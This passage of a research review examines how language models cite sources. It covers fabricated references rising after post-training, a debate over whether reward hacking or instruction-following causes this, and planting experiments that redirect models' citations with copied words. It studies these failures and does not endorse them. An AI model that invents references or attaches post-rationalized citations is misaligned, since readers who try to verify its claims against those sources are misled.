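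The absolute rates are also uncertain. Naboulsi labeled 150 references by hand, with no second labeler. The automatic procedure found 78% of the fabricated ones, and 78% of the references it called fabricated really were.

### What happens when the prompt asks for references

Naboulsi's clearest result comes from changing only the prompt. Each model answered four versions of every question. One was the question alone, and the other three each added a request for at least two academic citations, permission to admit uncertainty, or a request for a thorough answer of at least three paragraphs.

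| | Bare question | Request for citations | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 points |
| Post-trained models | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 points |

The two changes differ by 47.8 points, and Naboulsi reports this interaction as his main finding. He notes that the base models mostly stopped citing when asked for citations, so the drop among them doesn't mean that they became more careful. He also added three more models. One of them, a base version of Qwen2.5-72B, behaved like a post-trained model, and its fabrication rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7%. With the three models included, the interaction shrank to 41.5 points, but the increase among post-trained models was almost unchanged at 39.8 points, which makes that increase the more dependable result.

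Longer answers have more room for references, but length is not the main reason that asking for citations raises fabrication. The three-paragraph prompt was meant to test the effect of length, since it asks for a longer answer without mentioning sources. Post-trained models fabricated references in 45.5% of their answers to this prompt, 28.4 points less than when they were asked for citations.

Part of the gap depends on a correction. Naboulsi had planned to trust every reference that the databases confirmed, but a hand check of 20 such references found that 8 were fake, so he had the language model review most of the rest. Under the original plan, the gap is 12.6 points and the interaction is 33.5, both still well above the thresholds he had set in advance.

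The length control doesn't hold the number of references constant. Answers to the citation prompt contained an average of 1.48 references, compared with 0.97 for the three-paragraph prompt. Each additional reference is another chance for a fake. Adjusting for the number of references reduced the interaction in the fifteen-model analysis from an odds ratio of 6.75 to 2.28. Naboulsi points out that this adjustment doesn't neatly separate the effect of citing more from the effect of citing worse, because asking for citations causes the extra references.

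Allowing the models to admit uncertainty, by contrast, lowered their fabrication rate from 29% to 8% across all twelve models on questions with obscure sources, and from 55% to 14% on questions with no source. The models evidently don't have to invent a reference every time they lack one.

### Reward hacking or following instructions

Naboulsi had made a more specific prediction for the reward-hacking account. He expected fabrication to rise most steeply on questions with obscure sources, because a real reference exists for them but the model is unlikely to remember it. Instead, fabrication rose at about the same rate as on questions with known sources (odds ratio 1.09 per stage, confidence interval 0.98 to 1.21).

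With twelve models, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the size he had registered. With fifteen, the chance was 83%, and the estimate moved slightly in the other direction, to 0.93. That is some evidence against the prediction, although the chance of detecting the effect was lower (69%) under the stricter threshold he used to correct for multiple tests.

In another experiment, Naboulsi tested whether a reward with no information about whether references exist would favour the models that fabricate more. He trained a simple preference model on four surface features: the number of references, their format, and how plausible the author names and the venues looked. Given pairs of answers from OLMo 2, it preferred the final model's answer to the base model's in 86% of cases. When both answers had the same number of references, this fell to 52%, close to chance. So the preference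 model was rewarding the number of references, and convincing details added almost nothing.

This experiment shows what a reward based on the number of references would encourage, but not that the people who trained Tülu or OLMo used such a reward, because it didn't include any of their reward models.

Instruction-following explains the same results without reward hacking. Post-training teaches models to follow instructions. A model asked for two citations it can't look up can comply only by writing references from memory, and some of those will be wrong. This account predicts the large effect of the citation prompt, the weaker response of most base models and the drop when the prompt permits uncertainty. Naboulsi acknowledges that his length control doesn't rule it out.

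The timing of the increase also favours an explanation that doesn't depend on rewards. In supervised fine-tuning, the model only learns to imitate example answers, so it has no reward to exploit. If those answers contain facts the model doesn't know, imitating them may teach it to make things up. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) found that models learn such examples slowly, and that their tendency to hallucinate increases linearly as they learn them. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) found that the answers in unfamiliar examples influence how the model later responds to unfamiliar questions, so examples that say "I don't know" can teach it to say so too.

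In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) rewrote training answers to keep only the claims that the base model could consistently recall. Models trained on the rewritten answers made fewer factual errors and were better at declining questions they couldn't answer. These studies concern facts in general rather than references, but a reference in a training answer is often a detail that the model doesn't know. The contract IDs are an extreme case, because no model could have known them before fine-tuning.

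Preference training may still have contributed, since the odds of fabrication rose again at that stage. But post-training may also reduce fabrication in some models. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), an audit of fabricated references, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano cited much less than the other models and had the lowest rates of fabrication. The audit suggests that their training may have taught them to cite only when confident.

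Naboulsi's study can't distinguish reward hacking from instruction-following because it compares finished models and never changes the reward. Distinguishing them would require training two copies of one fine-tuned model on the same prompts, rewarding one for the number of references and the other only for references that exist. If the first copy then fabricated more references while both followed other instructions equally well, the reward would be the likely cause.

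## Citing before, during or after writing the answer

The models in the two studies above had no passages to choose from. A model given passages can choose its sources before, while or after it writes the answer. The order matters because a choice can depend only on text that already exists.

### One question, three orders

Buchmann and Gurevych's *Citation Failure in LLMs* (2025) gives an example in which a user asks when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Passage 2 gives Kinshasa as the capital, and passage 4 reports a coup there on 28 March 2004. A complete answer is "28 March 2004 [2][4]".

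In evidence-first citation, the model has to pick passages 2 and 4 using only the question and the passages. It then writes the date with its selection in its context. In generation-time citation, it writes the date before the markers, so when it cites, it can match the date word for word with passage 4 but not with passage 2. In post-hoc citation, the finished answer goes to a separate step, which may be another call to the same model, a different model or a search engine. If that step receives only "28 March 2004", nothing points to passage 2 unless it also receives the question, which contains the words "capital" and "Congo".

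| Order | Text available when choosing the source | Text available when writing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence-first | Question and passages | Question, selected evidence and usually the passages |
| Generation-time | Question, passages and the statement just written | Question, passages and any earlier statements and citations |
| Post-hoc | Finished answer and passages, sometimes the question | Question, and the passages if retrieval came first |

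For evidence-first citation, the chain rule splits the output the other way round:

p(citation, answer | question, passages) = p(citation | question, passages) × p(answer | citation, question, passages)

When a model cites before answering, the citation can influence the answer. But the answer may not depend on the cited text, because the model can still draw on the other passages and its parametric memory. A model that reasons at length before responding may also have settled on the answer before selecting any evidence, even though the citation appears first.

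### Generation-time and post-hoc citation compared

*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia et al., 2025) compared citing while writing the answer with citing afterwards on four datasets. ALCE and LongBench-Cite contain questions, REASONS contains sentences from scientific papers that need a reference, and FEVER contains factual claims to verify. Nearly all the methods used the same model, Llama-3.1-8B. When citing afterwards on ALCE and LongBench-Cite, the model first drafted an answer without citations.

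Coverage is the share of the reference citations that appear in the answer. Saxena and colleagues' "citation correctness" is an F1 score against the reference citations, so it doesn't directly measure whether a passage supports a claim. The table gives the results for the basic methods with retrieval, which are the most alike apart from when they cite.

| Dataset | Coverage, generation-time | Coverage, post-hoc | Correctness, generation-time | Correctness, post-hoc |
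|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 34.0% | 62.0% | 31.9% | 34.0% |
| LongBench-Cite | 57.7% | 78.0% | 16.7% | 9.3% |
| REASONS | 80.2% | 81.4% | 28.2% | 27.2% |
| FEVER | 70.2% | 75.4% | 76.9% | 67.1% |

Post-hoc citation had higher coverage than generation-time citation on all four datasets but lower correctness on three. When more elaborate methods were compared on ALCE, the post-hoc method reached 75% coverage and 42% correctness, both about twice the generation-time method's figures. On FEVER, the generation-time method had higher correctness (94% against 77%). These methods differ in much more than when they cite, since the post-hoc method retrieves and verifies evidence repeatedly, while the generation-time method uses chain-of-thought prompting. Two human annotators judged that the citations supported every claim in 78% of post-hoc outputs and 69% of generation-time outputs.

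Saxena and colleagues recommend post-hoc citation for most high-stakes uses and generation-time citation where precision matters most. Some oddities in their results make the post-hoc recommendation hard to rely on. They define coverage and recall almost identically, but report 88% recall and 27% coverage for one method on FEVER. Their simplest post-hoc prompt asks for the answer and its citation markers in a single response, which is hard to distinguish from generation-time citation. They conclude that retrieval improves citations most, yet that prompt scored 88% for correctness on ALCE without retrieval, while post-hoc citation with retrieval scored 34%.

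The comparison also leaves reliance open, because the experimenters did not change any passages to see whether the answers changed.

### Right answers with too few citations

A citation score can be low because the answer is wrong, so no passage could support it. Buchmann and Gurevych call this response failure and reserve "citation failure" for a correct answer with incomplete evidence, such as "28 March 2004 [4]".

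To separate the two, they built the CiteControl benchmark from four datasets with known answers and evidence. Each question comes with about 20 passages. They tested 18 models that cited passages while writing their answers. The table shows the share of necessary passages that four of the models cited on questions they answered correctly.

| Model | RepliQA (one passage needed) | MuSiQue (two to four needed) | NeoQA (about two needed) |
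|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 41.4% | 14.1% | 8.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.6% | 54.3% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.8% | 76.1% | 81.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 87.0% | 93.8% |

Models with at least 3 billion parameters almost always found the evidence when one passage was enough. When the answer required several passages, most models cited only some of them. They usually included the passage that contained the answer and left out those for earlier steps in the reasoning.

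Whether such an omission is a fault depends on whether citations are meant to show what the model used or to let readers check the answer. A model may have learned in training that Kinshasa is the capital. If it didn't use passage 2, omitting the citation is faithful, but it gives readers less to check the answer against. Buchmann and Gurevych still expect models to cite the passage, because they want readers to be able to verify the whole answer.

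However, memory doesn't seem to explain most of the omissions. On MuSiQue, models cited more completely when the relevant information had probably been in their training data. *Compute Globally, Materialize Locally* (Cai and Cai, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It swapped values in passages to see which passages multi-hop answers depended on. The answers left 20.7% of those passages uncited, while only 1.5% of the citations were decorative.

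Buchmann and Gurevych then tried to improve the citations without retraining the models. They gave each passage three kinds of score: the probability that the model would cite it, the attention the model paid to it while writing the answer, and how well a search engine matched it to the question and answer. They used a weighted sum of the scores to choose which passages to cite. Averaged over the datasets, this improved on the six models' own citations by at least 5% in relative terms. The only exception among the individual results was Qwen3-32B on a summarisation dataset.

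Attention scores were best at finding the passage that contained the answer, while search scores did better on earlier steps because search could use the question. Given the question and the correct answer, one search model found 70.4% of the evidence on MuSiQue, while Llama-3.3-70B cited only 49.1% of the evidence for its own correct answers. As with the citations that Granite added to Llama's answers, a good match doesn't show how Llama reached those answers.

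### Requiring a quote after every claim

A stricter citation format might push a model to use its sources. Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, tested a format called FullCite, in which a document ID and a verbatim quote follow every claim. They tried three ways of getting two open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, to produce it:

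- Baseline: the prompt asks for the format.
- Constrained: a program allows only tokens that fit the format and, inside a quote, the source document. If the model gets stuck, it starts again, up to three times.
- Post-hoc: the model writes its quotes freely, and a program replaces each near-miss with the most similar text in the cited document.

In all three settings, the model writes a claim and then its citation. The "post-hoc" setting is therefore generation-time citation with a repair step. The program doesn't add citations to a finished answer.

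The tests used the general questions in ASQA, biomedical questions from BioASQ and questions by experts in 32 fields from ExpertQA.

| | Baseline | Constrained | Post-hoc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average citation ratio, ASQA | 17.0% | 36.1% | 49.3% |
| Average citation ratio, BioASQ | 9.8% | 9.7% | 10.3% |
| Yes/no answers with citations, BioASQ | 35.6% | 90.4% | 91.5% |
| Refusals, ASQA | 0.2% | 56.6% | 41.7% |
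| Refusals, BioASQ | 0.0% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Citations to the first two of five documents, BioASQ | 81.8% | 83.9% | 82.3% |

The refusals occur when every retry fails and the system returns "Cannot answer using provided documents." On ASQA, this happened for roughly 40% of questions with quote repair and more than half without it, although in the baseline the models answered nearly all of them.

The models may have failed to back those baseline answers with quotes for reasons other than having answered from memory. Yeginbergen and colleagues suggest that some documents may lack explicit evidence, even though they had tried to filter such documents out. Some of the failures were copying errors, since repairing near-misses cut refusals by 15 points. The retry procedure may have made copying harder, because it started at a temperature of 0.7 and raised it by 0.5 after each failure, which made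 the output more random.

The models' preference for early documents barely changed between settings, even when they had to provide a quote. If citations were spread evenly over BioASQ's five documents, 40% would go to the first two, but the models gave them more than 80%.

Its effect on the answers was mixed. The next table gives macro-F1 for yes/no questions and ROUGE-L, a measure of wording shared with the reference answer, for the other questions.

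| Questions | No citations | Baseline | Constrained | Post-hoc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA, factual | 12.5 | 26.7 | 12.5 | 15.3 |
| BioASQ, factual | 36.7 | 42.2 | 52.3 | 52.6 |
| BioASQ, lists | 30.7 | 41.8 | 46.2 | 48.1 |
| BioASQ, yes/no | 38.6 | 81.8 | 63.9 | 69.5 |
| ExpertQA, yes/no | 49.0 | 60.7 | 38.5 | 48.4 |

On BioASQ's factual and list questions, models scored higher when asked for citations, and higher still when the format was enforced. That could be because they read the documents more closely or because they reused more of the documents' wording, which ROUGE-L may reward. On ASQA, enforcing the format erased most of the gain, presumably because so many answers became refusals.

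The baseline's higher macro-F1 on yes/no questions means that enforcing citations made these answers worse, since macro-F1 measures whether the yes or no was right. Yeginbergen and colleagues instead attribute the baseline's lead to missing citations and don't count it as good performance. However, the scores without citations are a poor point of comparison. Coin tosses would score close to 50 on the BioASQ yes/no questions, well above the reported 38.6, which suggests some other problem with that run.

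### A regulatory system trained to quote

FullCite changes only the prompt and the decoding. In *Reducing Detail Hallucinations in Long-Context Regulatory Understanding via Targeted Preference Optimization*, Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) trained models to quote. Their system reads up to 15 regulatory documents and judges whether a facility complies with them. Its structured output (JSON) gives a document, a segment and a quote for each requirement.

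In their example, a hydrogen storage facility operates at 75.0 MPa, but the standard allows at most 70.0 MPa. The untrained model gave the limit as 75.0 MPa, apparently copying it from the question. The trained model wrote "Storage pressure <= 70.0 MPa", cited segment 1 of the standard and quoted "shall not exceed 70.0 MPa".

The training loss has two parts:

total loss = preference loss + 0.5 × evidence loss

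evidence loss = − average over citations of log p(quote | input, document, segment)

The input is the question and the regulatory documents. The evidence loss gives the model the address of the correct segment and trains it to produce the correct quote. It neither trains the model to predict the stated requirement, "Storage pressure <= 70.0 MPa", nor conditions the quote on it. As printed, this loss therefore doesn't train the model to find the segment or to make the requirement agree with the quote.

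In the JSON, the requirement comes before the quote given as evidence for it, so a model generating the whole output would condition the quote on the requirement. Even if the loss were computed that way, it would directly train only the quote to fit the requirement.

The preference loss does act on the requirement. It is direct preference optimization on pairs of responses that differ in one detail, such as 70.0 and 75.0 MPa, or "shall" and "should", so training can change their probabilities. Reading the document is the obvious way to tell which detail is right, especially because 150 of the 322 documents are synthetic. The test documents did not appear in training, so a model could not have memorised their details during that training.

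An ablation study on Qwen2.5-7B shows what each part of the loss contributed. A detail error is a wrong threshold, unit, scope, level of obligation or condition. Evidence F1 measures how closely the citations match those of human experts.

| Training | Correct compliance judgments | Detail errors | Evidence F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 28% | 40% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 73% | 19% | 56% |
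| Full method | 82% | 11% | 73% |
| Without the evidence loss | 80% | 12% | 66% |
| Without the one-detail pairs | 77% | 15% | 64% |

In this system, removing the evidence loss lowered evidence F1 by 7 points but raised detail errors by only one point, about the variation between training runs. Training on quotes therefore improved the citations and left the answers nearly unchanged, as expected if a loss on citation tokens affects the answer only through shared weights. Training on answers may do equally little for citations, since reinforcement learning for correct answers did not measurably make citations more faithful in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*.

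The system's automatic check on quotes is fairly weak. A quote passes if it appears word for word in the cited segment or scores at least 0.9 on BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning. A long sentence with one changed number could well pass, although changed numbers are among the errors the system is meant to prevent. The check also doesn't compare the quote with the requirement. In the hydrogen example, the model states that operators need certification above 50 MPa, but its quote, "must hold valid certification", doesn't mention pressure. Even with this weak check, only 68% of the trained model's quotes passed, up from 35% before training.

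### Whether post-hoc citation is unfaithful by design

A post-hoc citation is added after the answer, so it can't have helped the model write that answer, but it can still be faithful. Faithfulness depends on whether the cited passage influenced the answer, and a passage can do that before it is cited.

The objection does apply to similarity search, which returns passage 4 for "28 March 2004" whether the date came from that passage or from the model's training.

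Other post-hoc methods, such as ContextCite, remove a passage from the context and measure how much less likely the same answer becomes. These methods need a finished answer, but they measure influence more directly than a citation marker the model writes itself. AT2, one of the attention methods that Buchmann and Gurevych tested, learns to predict the effect of such removals from the model's attention.

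Writing the citation together with the answer gives no comparable guarantee. In *Cited but Unused*, models with more than 1.5 billion parameters attached citations to 89–100% of the claims they made from memory, about as often as they did for claims from the passages.

### Whether quoting first guarantees reliance

Evidence-first citation has a better claim to producing reliance, because the selected text exists before the answer does. Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, developed an early version for summaries and long answers:

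1. The model copies relevant spans of text from the documents.
2. It groups the spans, with one group for each planned sentence.
3. It writes each sentence from its group and the sentences before it. The group then serves as the citation.

Human annotators found that 94.4% of sentences in the long answers were fully supported, compared with 87.6% for ordinary generation-time citation. For summaries, the figure was lower than with generation-time citation (79.9% against 89.3%). Checking a sentence took about half as long because the citations were much shorter.

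The errors show how a model can choose spans first and still draw on other text when it writes. In step 3, the prompt contained the documents with the chosen spans highlighted, so the model could still read the text around them. Annotators found 109 unsupported sentences in the summaries. About 42% of these had partial support, and the details missing from the chosen span often came from the same sentence or the one next to it, so the model had relied on more of the document than it cited. Showing the model only the spans would prevent this, though it could still answer from memory.

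Changing the order may also have little effect on which evidence a model selects. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026) compared the evidence that models selected when they wrote their explanation first and when they wrote it last. The average overlap was 0.87, where 1 means identical. The prompt apparently determined most of the choice before the model wrote anything.

Citing first can lower performance. Akarajaradwong, Chaksangchaichot and colleagues (2025), in *Can Group Relative Policy Optimization Improve Thai Legal Reasoning and Question Answering?*, trained models with rewards for citing the right laws. When they retrained with the citations before the answer, the results were worse on nearly all measures. This could mean that the answers relied on the citations, since a wrong citation can mislead only an answer that depends on it. Or the new format may have been harder to learn.

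Only changing the evidence can show whether an answer depends on it. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) describes such tests on agents that look for evidence before answering. Some edits, such as paraphrases, should leave the answer unchanged, while others, such as deleting a fact or altering a value, should change it. The agents handled 92% of the paraphrases correctly, but an answer from memory wouldn't change after a paraphrase either.

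The deletions are more informative. In one case, an agent named a museum founder's birthplace, and the experimenters removed the sentence supporting that answer. The trained agent detected the missing support and changed its final response. The study presents this as an illustration, not as evidence of how often it happens.

These edits change what the agent can find, so they test reliance on the evidence as a whole. To test reliance on a selected quote, an experimenter could let the model quote "28 March 2004" from passage 4, change the date in the quote but not in the passage, and then let the model write its answer. An answer with the new date would show that the model used its quote. An answer with the old date would mean that it used the passage or its memory instead, and changing the passage as well would help to tell which.

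## Planting an answer's words in the wrong passage

The planting test leaves the evidence in place and looks at the citation, whereas editing the evidence shows whether the answer changes. An experimenter copies a few words of the answer into a passage that doesn't support it, then runs the model again to see whether it now cites that passage. If it does, a few matching words were enough to produce the citation. Wallat and colleagues described the test in a December 2024 preprint as a check of their condition that irrelevant text shouldn't change the citations of an unchanged answer.

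### Apollo Creed and the State of the Union

Wallat and colleagues, who published the study in July 2025, tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to ground its answers in documents. They used 1,444 questions from Natural Questions (NQ), a collection of real user questions that can be answered from Wikipedia. Each prompt contained five Wikipedia passages of about 100 tokens each.

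Command R+ answers in four steps: it predicts which passages are relevant, predicts which ones it will cite, writes an answer without citations, and then rewrites it with them. This resembles evidence-first citation, but the model can depart from its early selection. It cited every passage it had selected in 820 answers and only some of them in 522.

The planting test builds on these answers:

1. Record an answer and its citations. Asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, the model answers "Carl Weathers" and cites passages 1 and 2.
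2. Append the cited words to a different passage. In this example, an article about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address now breaks off with "Carl Weathers".
3. Run the model again with the doctored passage in its prompt.
4. If the same words appear in the new answer, check whether their citations include the doctored passage. If the words don't appear, discard the case.

Command R+ again named Carl Weathers, and this time it cited Nixon's address as well as the two original passages.

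Wallat and colleagues planted words in three kinds of passage.

| Passage that received the words | Tests built | Same words in the new answer | Doctored passage cited | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, from another question's results | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% |
| Judged relevant by the model but not cited | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% |
| Cited for a different statement | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% |

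The paper summarizes this as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness, but the 57% is only the share of doctored passages that were cited. Command R+ can cite several passages for one statement, so it can add the doctored passage and keep the others. Its citations of passages 1 and 2 for Carl Weathers may have been faithful both times.

The rates also exclude the tests in which the answer's wording changed, about a third of the total. If all of these counted as cases where the citation did not follow the words, the rates would be 9%, 39% and 35%.

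The gap between random and relevant passages may come partly from the experiment's design. Wallat and colleagues added the random passage to the end of the list but left relevant passages in place, and Command R+ cites the first passage more than twice as often as the fifth. A relevant passage is also more reasonable to cite once it contains the answer's words. For example, an article about *Rocky* that ends in "Carl Weathers" comes close to answering the question.

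### The Joker and a control without the planted words

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test in September 2026 for *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model. They took about 500 questions from each of four datasets. NQ, QAMPARI and HAGRID draw on Wikipedia, and RAGTruth draws on other web pages. For each question, they gave the model five passages and instructed it to end every sentence with exactly one citation, and to reply "I don't know" if the passages didn't contain the answer.

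Command R+ marks the exact words a citation covers, but Qwen doesn't, so Khan and Bhuyan planted the sentence's longest run of four consecutive words, measured in characters.

In one case, Qwen was asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It correctly named Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, an article about him that mentions the role. Khan and Bhuyan then appended "Heath Ledger plays the" to passage 4, a plot summary of a *Batman* television episode, and ran the model again. Qwen gave the same answer but cited passage 4 instead, although the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

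The one-citation rule makes this test more demanding than the one on Command R+, because Qwen can cite the doctored passage only by dropping the one it cited before.

Khan and Bhuyan also added a control. A model might cite a doctored passage for reasons that have nothing to do with the planted words, so they estimated how often it would cite the same passage without them and subtracted:

Attr = P(cite | planted) − P(cite | control)

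Attr is the attributable rate, the part of the result that the planted words caused. The control has a different value in each of the three variants.

**Relevant but uncited passages.** The control must be 0 for these passages. Removing the four planted words restores the original prompt exactly, and the model always chooses the most probable next token, so it writes its original answer again. The experimenters chose the passage because that answer didn't cite it for the claim.

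**Random passages.** Khan and Bhuyan replaced an uncited passage with one from another question before planting the words. The replacement could itself attract a citation, so they also tested it without the planted words. In this control, the study's four models together cited the foreign passage in only 17 of 7,625 cases (0.2%).

For passages that the original answer cited for something else, the control depends on what counts as a success. If a citation anywhere in the new answer counts, the control is 100%, because the original answer already cited the passage. If only a citation for the same claim counts, the control is close to 0. To find the same claim in a reworded answer, Khan and Bhuyan took the sentence that shared the most words with the original sentence.

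The table gives the attributable rates for Qwen, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Relevant but uncited | Random | Cited for something else, same claim | Cited for something else, anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0 | 10.8 | 13.0 | −15.9 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 4.4 | 13.0 | −21.1 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 7.6 | 19.7 | −18.0 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 2.1 | 10.6 | −10.4 |

The last column shows that an uncorrected rate can mislead. On NQ, the model had cited all 69 passages before anyone planted words in them. Afterward, it cited 58 of them somewhere in its new answer, so the rate fell 16 points to 84%. Without the earlier rate, 84% would look like strong evidence of word matching.

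The first column contains the main results, and all four confidence intervals exclude zero. Khan and Bhuyan report that roughly one citation in seven moved on the Wikipedia datasets, which fits the results for NQ and HAGRID. Across all three datasets, the citation moved in 145 of 1,123 cases, or about one in eight. They can't explain why the rate is so much lower on RAGTruth, which has longer answers as well as different sources. They advise against quoting a rate from one dataset as a property of the model.

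### Which outcome the 55% counts

Wallat and colleagues had no such control, and their 55% figure is for passages the model had already cited for something else. If they had counted citations anywhere in the answer, the correction would eliminate the result, as it does for Qwen.

In the fourth step, they checked only whether the model cited the doctored passage for the planted statement. To make this comparison, they discarded cases in which that statement didn't recur. This corresponds to the "same claim" column, where Qwen's control is nearly zero (one case in 623 on RAGTruth and none on the other datasets). The 100% control therefore doesn't apply to the 55%, most of which probably remains after accounting for the near-zero control.

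"Probably" is necessary because nobody ran the control on Command R+. The argument that the control must be zero assumes the model gives the same answer whenever it gets the same prompt. If its output varied between runs, some citations would have moved without any planted words. The 12% for random passages needs a measured control even if the output doesn't vary, because adding a passage changes the prompt.

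Khan and Bhuyan also object to discarding answers in which the planted words don't recur. In their control runs, where nothing was planted, the same four words recurred in 60–74% of answers because the model had written them before. Recurrence therefore doesn't show that planting the words had any effect. Khan and Bhuyan kept every case in their own count.

Even without the control problem, Command R+'s 57% and Qwen's 14% on NQ would not be comparable. Command R+ could add a citation, while Qwen had to replace one. Wallat and colleagues planted the whole cited phrase, often a name that answers the question by itself. Khan and Bhuyan planted four words chosen by length, which might cut a phrase in half. The prompts and retrievers also differed. Any of these differences could account for much of the gap, and Khan and Bhuyan didn't test Command R+ with their own method.

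### What a moved citation shows about the answer

Both studies interpret a moved citation as a sign of post-rationalization, but the test supports only part of that interpretation.

In the Joker case, the citation changed between runs but the answer did not. This is evidence about the citation factor, p(citation | answer, question, passages), but it is little evidence about where the answer came from. Qwen may have remembered Heath Ledger's name, or it may have read the name in passage 1 and then picked a citation by matching words. If it read the name there, the answer relied on passage 1 and the original citation was faithful, even though the model chose citations unreliably. Distinguishing these possibilities would require removing or changing passage 1, which stayed in the prompt throughout.

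The test can also miss unfaithful citations. A model that answered from memory and then carefully chose a supporting passage wouldn't cite the wrong one because of four planted words, so it would pass with a rate of zero.

The 14% is therefore the share of citations that four misplaced words can redirect, not an upper or lower limit on the share that are unfaithful. It matters to readers because ordinary search results contain many passages that share a phrase with the answer without supporting it, and a model that matches phrases will sometimes cite them.

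### Whether the doctored passage is fair to cite

Khan and Bhuyan raise a more basic objection to their own interpretation. Their prompt tells the model to answer only from the passages. After planting, the doctored passage does contain some of the claim's words, so the model could be following the prompt when it adds the new citation.

The Joker case fits this reading better than the paper suggests. The television summary already mentions Batman and the Joker, and it now ends with "Heath Ledger plays the", which a person could easily complete. Also, for 186 of the 499 NQ questions, all five passages come from the same Wikipedia article, so the "wrong" passage is another part of the right article. This doesn't explain the overall result, though, since HAGRID has no such questions and its rate is about the same.

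The random passages are better evidence for word matching. Four words from the answer have no sensible context in a passage retrieved for an unrelated question, yet these passages received between half and three-quarters as many citations as relevant ones. The relevant passages' extra citations may include cases where the planted words made some sense in context.

Wallat and colleagues tested the objection more directly. When Command R+ had cited a doctored passage, they asked the question again with only that passage in the prompt. If the passage now contained the claim, the model should have been able to answer from it. The model produced the original statement again in 14–21% of cases, compared with 30–43% when the prompt contained passages it had originally cited. They conclude that most doctored passages did not contain the claim.

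The comparison supports their conclusion, but both figures are hard to interpret. Wallat and colleagues expected almost no recovery from the doctored passages and much more from the cited ones. They didn't run the questions without passages, so some of the 14–21% may have come from the model's memory. The low figure for the original passages suggests the wording of the answers varies, which would hide some cases where the model found the same fact but worded it differently.

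Khan and Bhuyan say someone should check a sample of the moved citations by hand, which they haven't done. A support checker could check all of them and separate the passages that now support the claim from those that only contain four of its words.

### Three agents trained to give right answers

Khan and Bhuyan mainly wanted to know whether reinforcement learning changes this behavior. They compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three search agents that other researchers had trained from it. These agents write a search query, read the results, reason about them and can search again before answering. Since all four models started from the same weights, differences between them should come from the later training.

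The agents come from *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), *ReSearch* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) and *R-Search* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025). All three used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards but rewarded slightly different things.

| Agent | What earns the reward |
|---|---|
| Search-R1 | A final answer that exactly matches the reference |
| ReSearch | Word overlap between the final answer and the reference, or 0.1 for the correct format if there is no overlap |
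| R-Search | Word overlap with the reference, plus useful evidence, plus the correct format |

The evidence reward in R-Search comes closest to rewarding the use of sources. Before answering, the agent copies relevant text from its search results. A separate model, Llama-3.2-3B, then answers the question using this text, and the agent gets a higher reward if that answer is right. This rewards the agent for finding useful text, but not for matching a sentence with the passage it came from.

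For the comparison, Khan and Bhuyan turned off searching and gave all the models the same five passages. They then subtracted the base model's attributable rate from each agent's:

DiD = Attr(agent) − Attr(base model)

The table gives results for relevant but uncited passages in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. DiD stands for difference-in-differences. A negative value means that planted words redirected the agent's citations less often than the base model's.

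| Dataset | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | −1.2 (−6.9 to 4.2) | +0.1 (−3.9 to 4.2) | +0.7 (−4.6 to 5.0) |
| QAMPARI | +4.3 (−0.5 to 9.7) | −1.6 (−5.1 to 2.3) | +3.1 (−1.4 to 7.3) |
| HAGRID | −0.9 (−4.9 to 3.2) | −1.2 (−4.9 to 2.5) | +3.8 (−0.3 to 8.0) |
| RAGTruth | +1.3 (−0.5 to 3.0) | +0.8 (−0.7 to 2.2) | +3.0 (1.2 to 4.8) |

Search-R1 and ReSearch sometimes score higher than the base model and sometimes lower, and none of these differences is statistically significant. Khan and Bhuyan conclude that rewarding correct answers doesn't make citations more faithful.

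How much the result rules out depends on the dataset. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 7 points. On NQ, where the base rate is 14.0%, a drop of that size would halve the problem, and on QAMPARI it would remove about three-quarters of it. A smaller improvement could easily have gone unnoticed. The interval for ReSearch on QAMPARI, for example, includes a drop from 9.1% to 4.0%. The estimates are more precise on RAGTruth, where no interval extends more than 0.7 points below zero. The data rule out the possibility that training eliminated the problem, but not a moderate improvement on Wikipedia questions. Khan and Bhuyan sometimes make the stronger claim that training left citation faithfulness exactly where it was.

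The planted words redirected a larger share of R-Search's citations than of the base model's on all four datasets. On RAGTruth, the shares were 5.9% and 2.9%. That difference is significant after correction for comparing three agents on that dataset (p = 0.002), and it would remain significant after correction for all twelve comparisons in the table.

The finding is weaker under other versions of the test. With random passages, R-Search's difference on RAGTruth shrinks to 1.8 points (p = 0.063). When a citation anywhere in the answer counts, the difference is 2.3 points (p = 0.224). The four datasets also share one agent, one prompt and one scoring rule, so they are not four independent confirmations.

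One possible cause is that R-Search was trained to copy evidence in its original wording, which could have made it more sensitive to exact words when it later chose a citation. The comparison can't test this guess.

### Why the reward gives no push towards better citations

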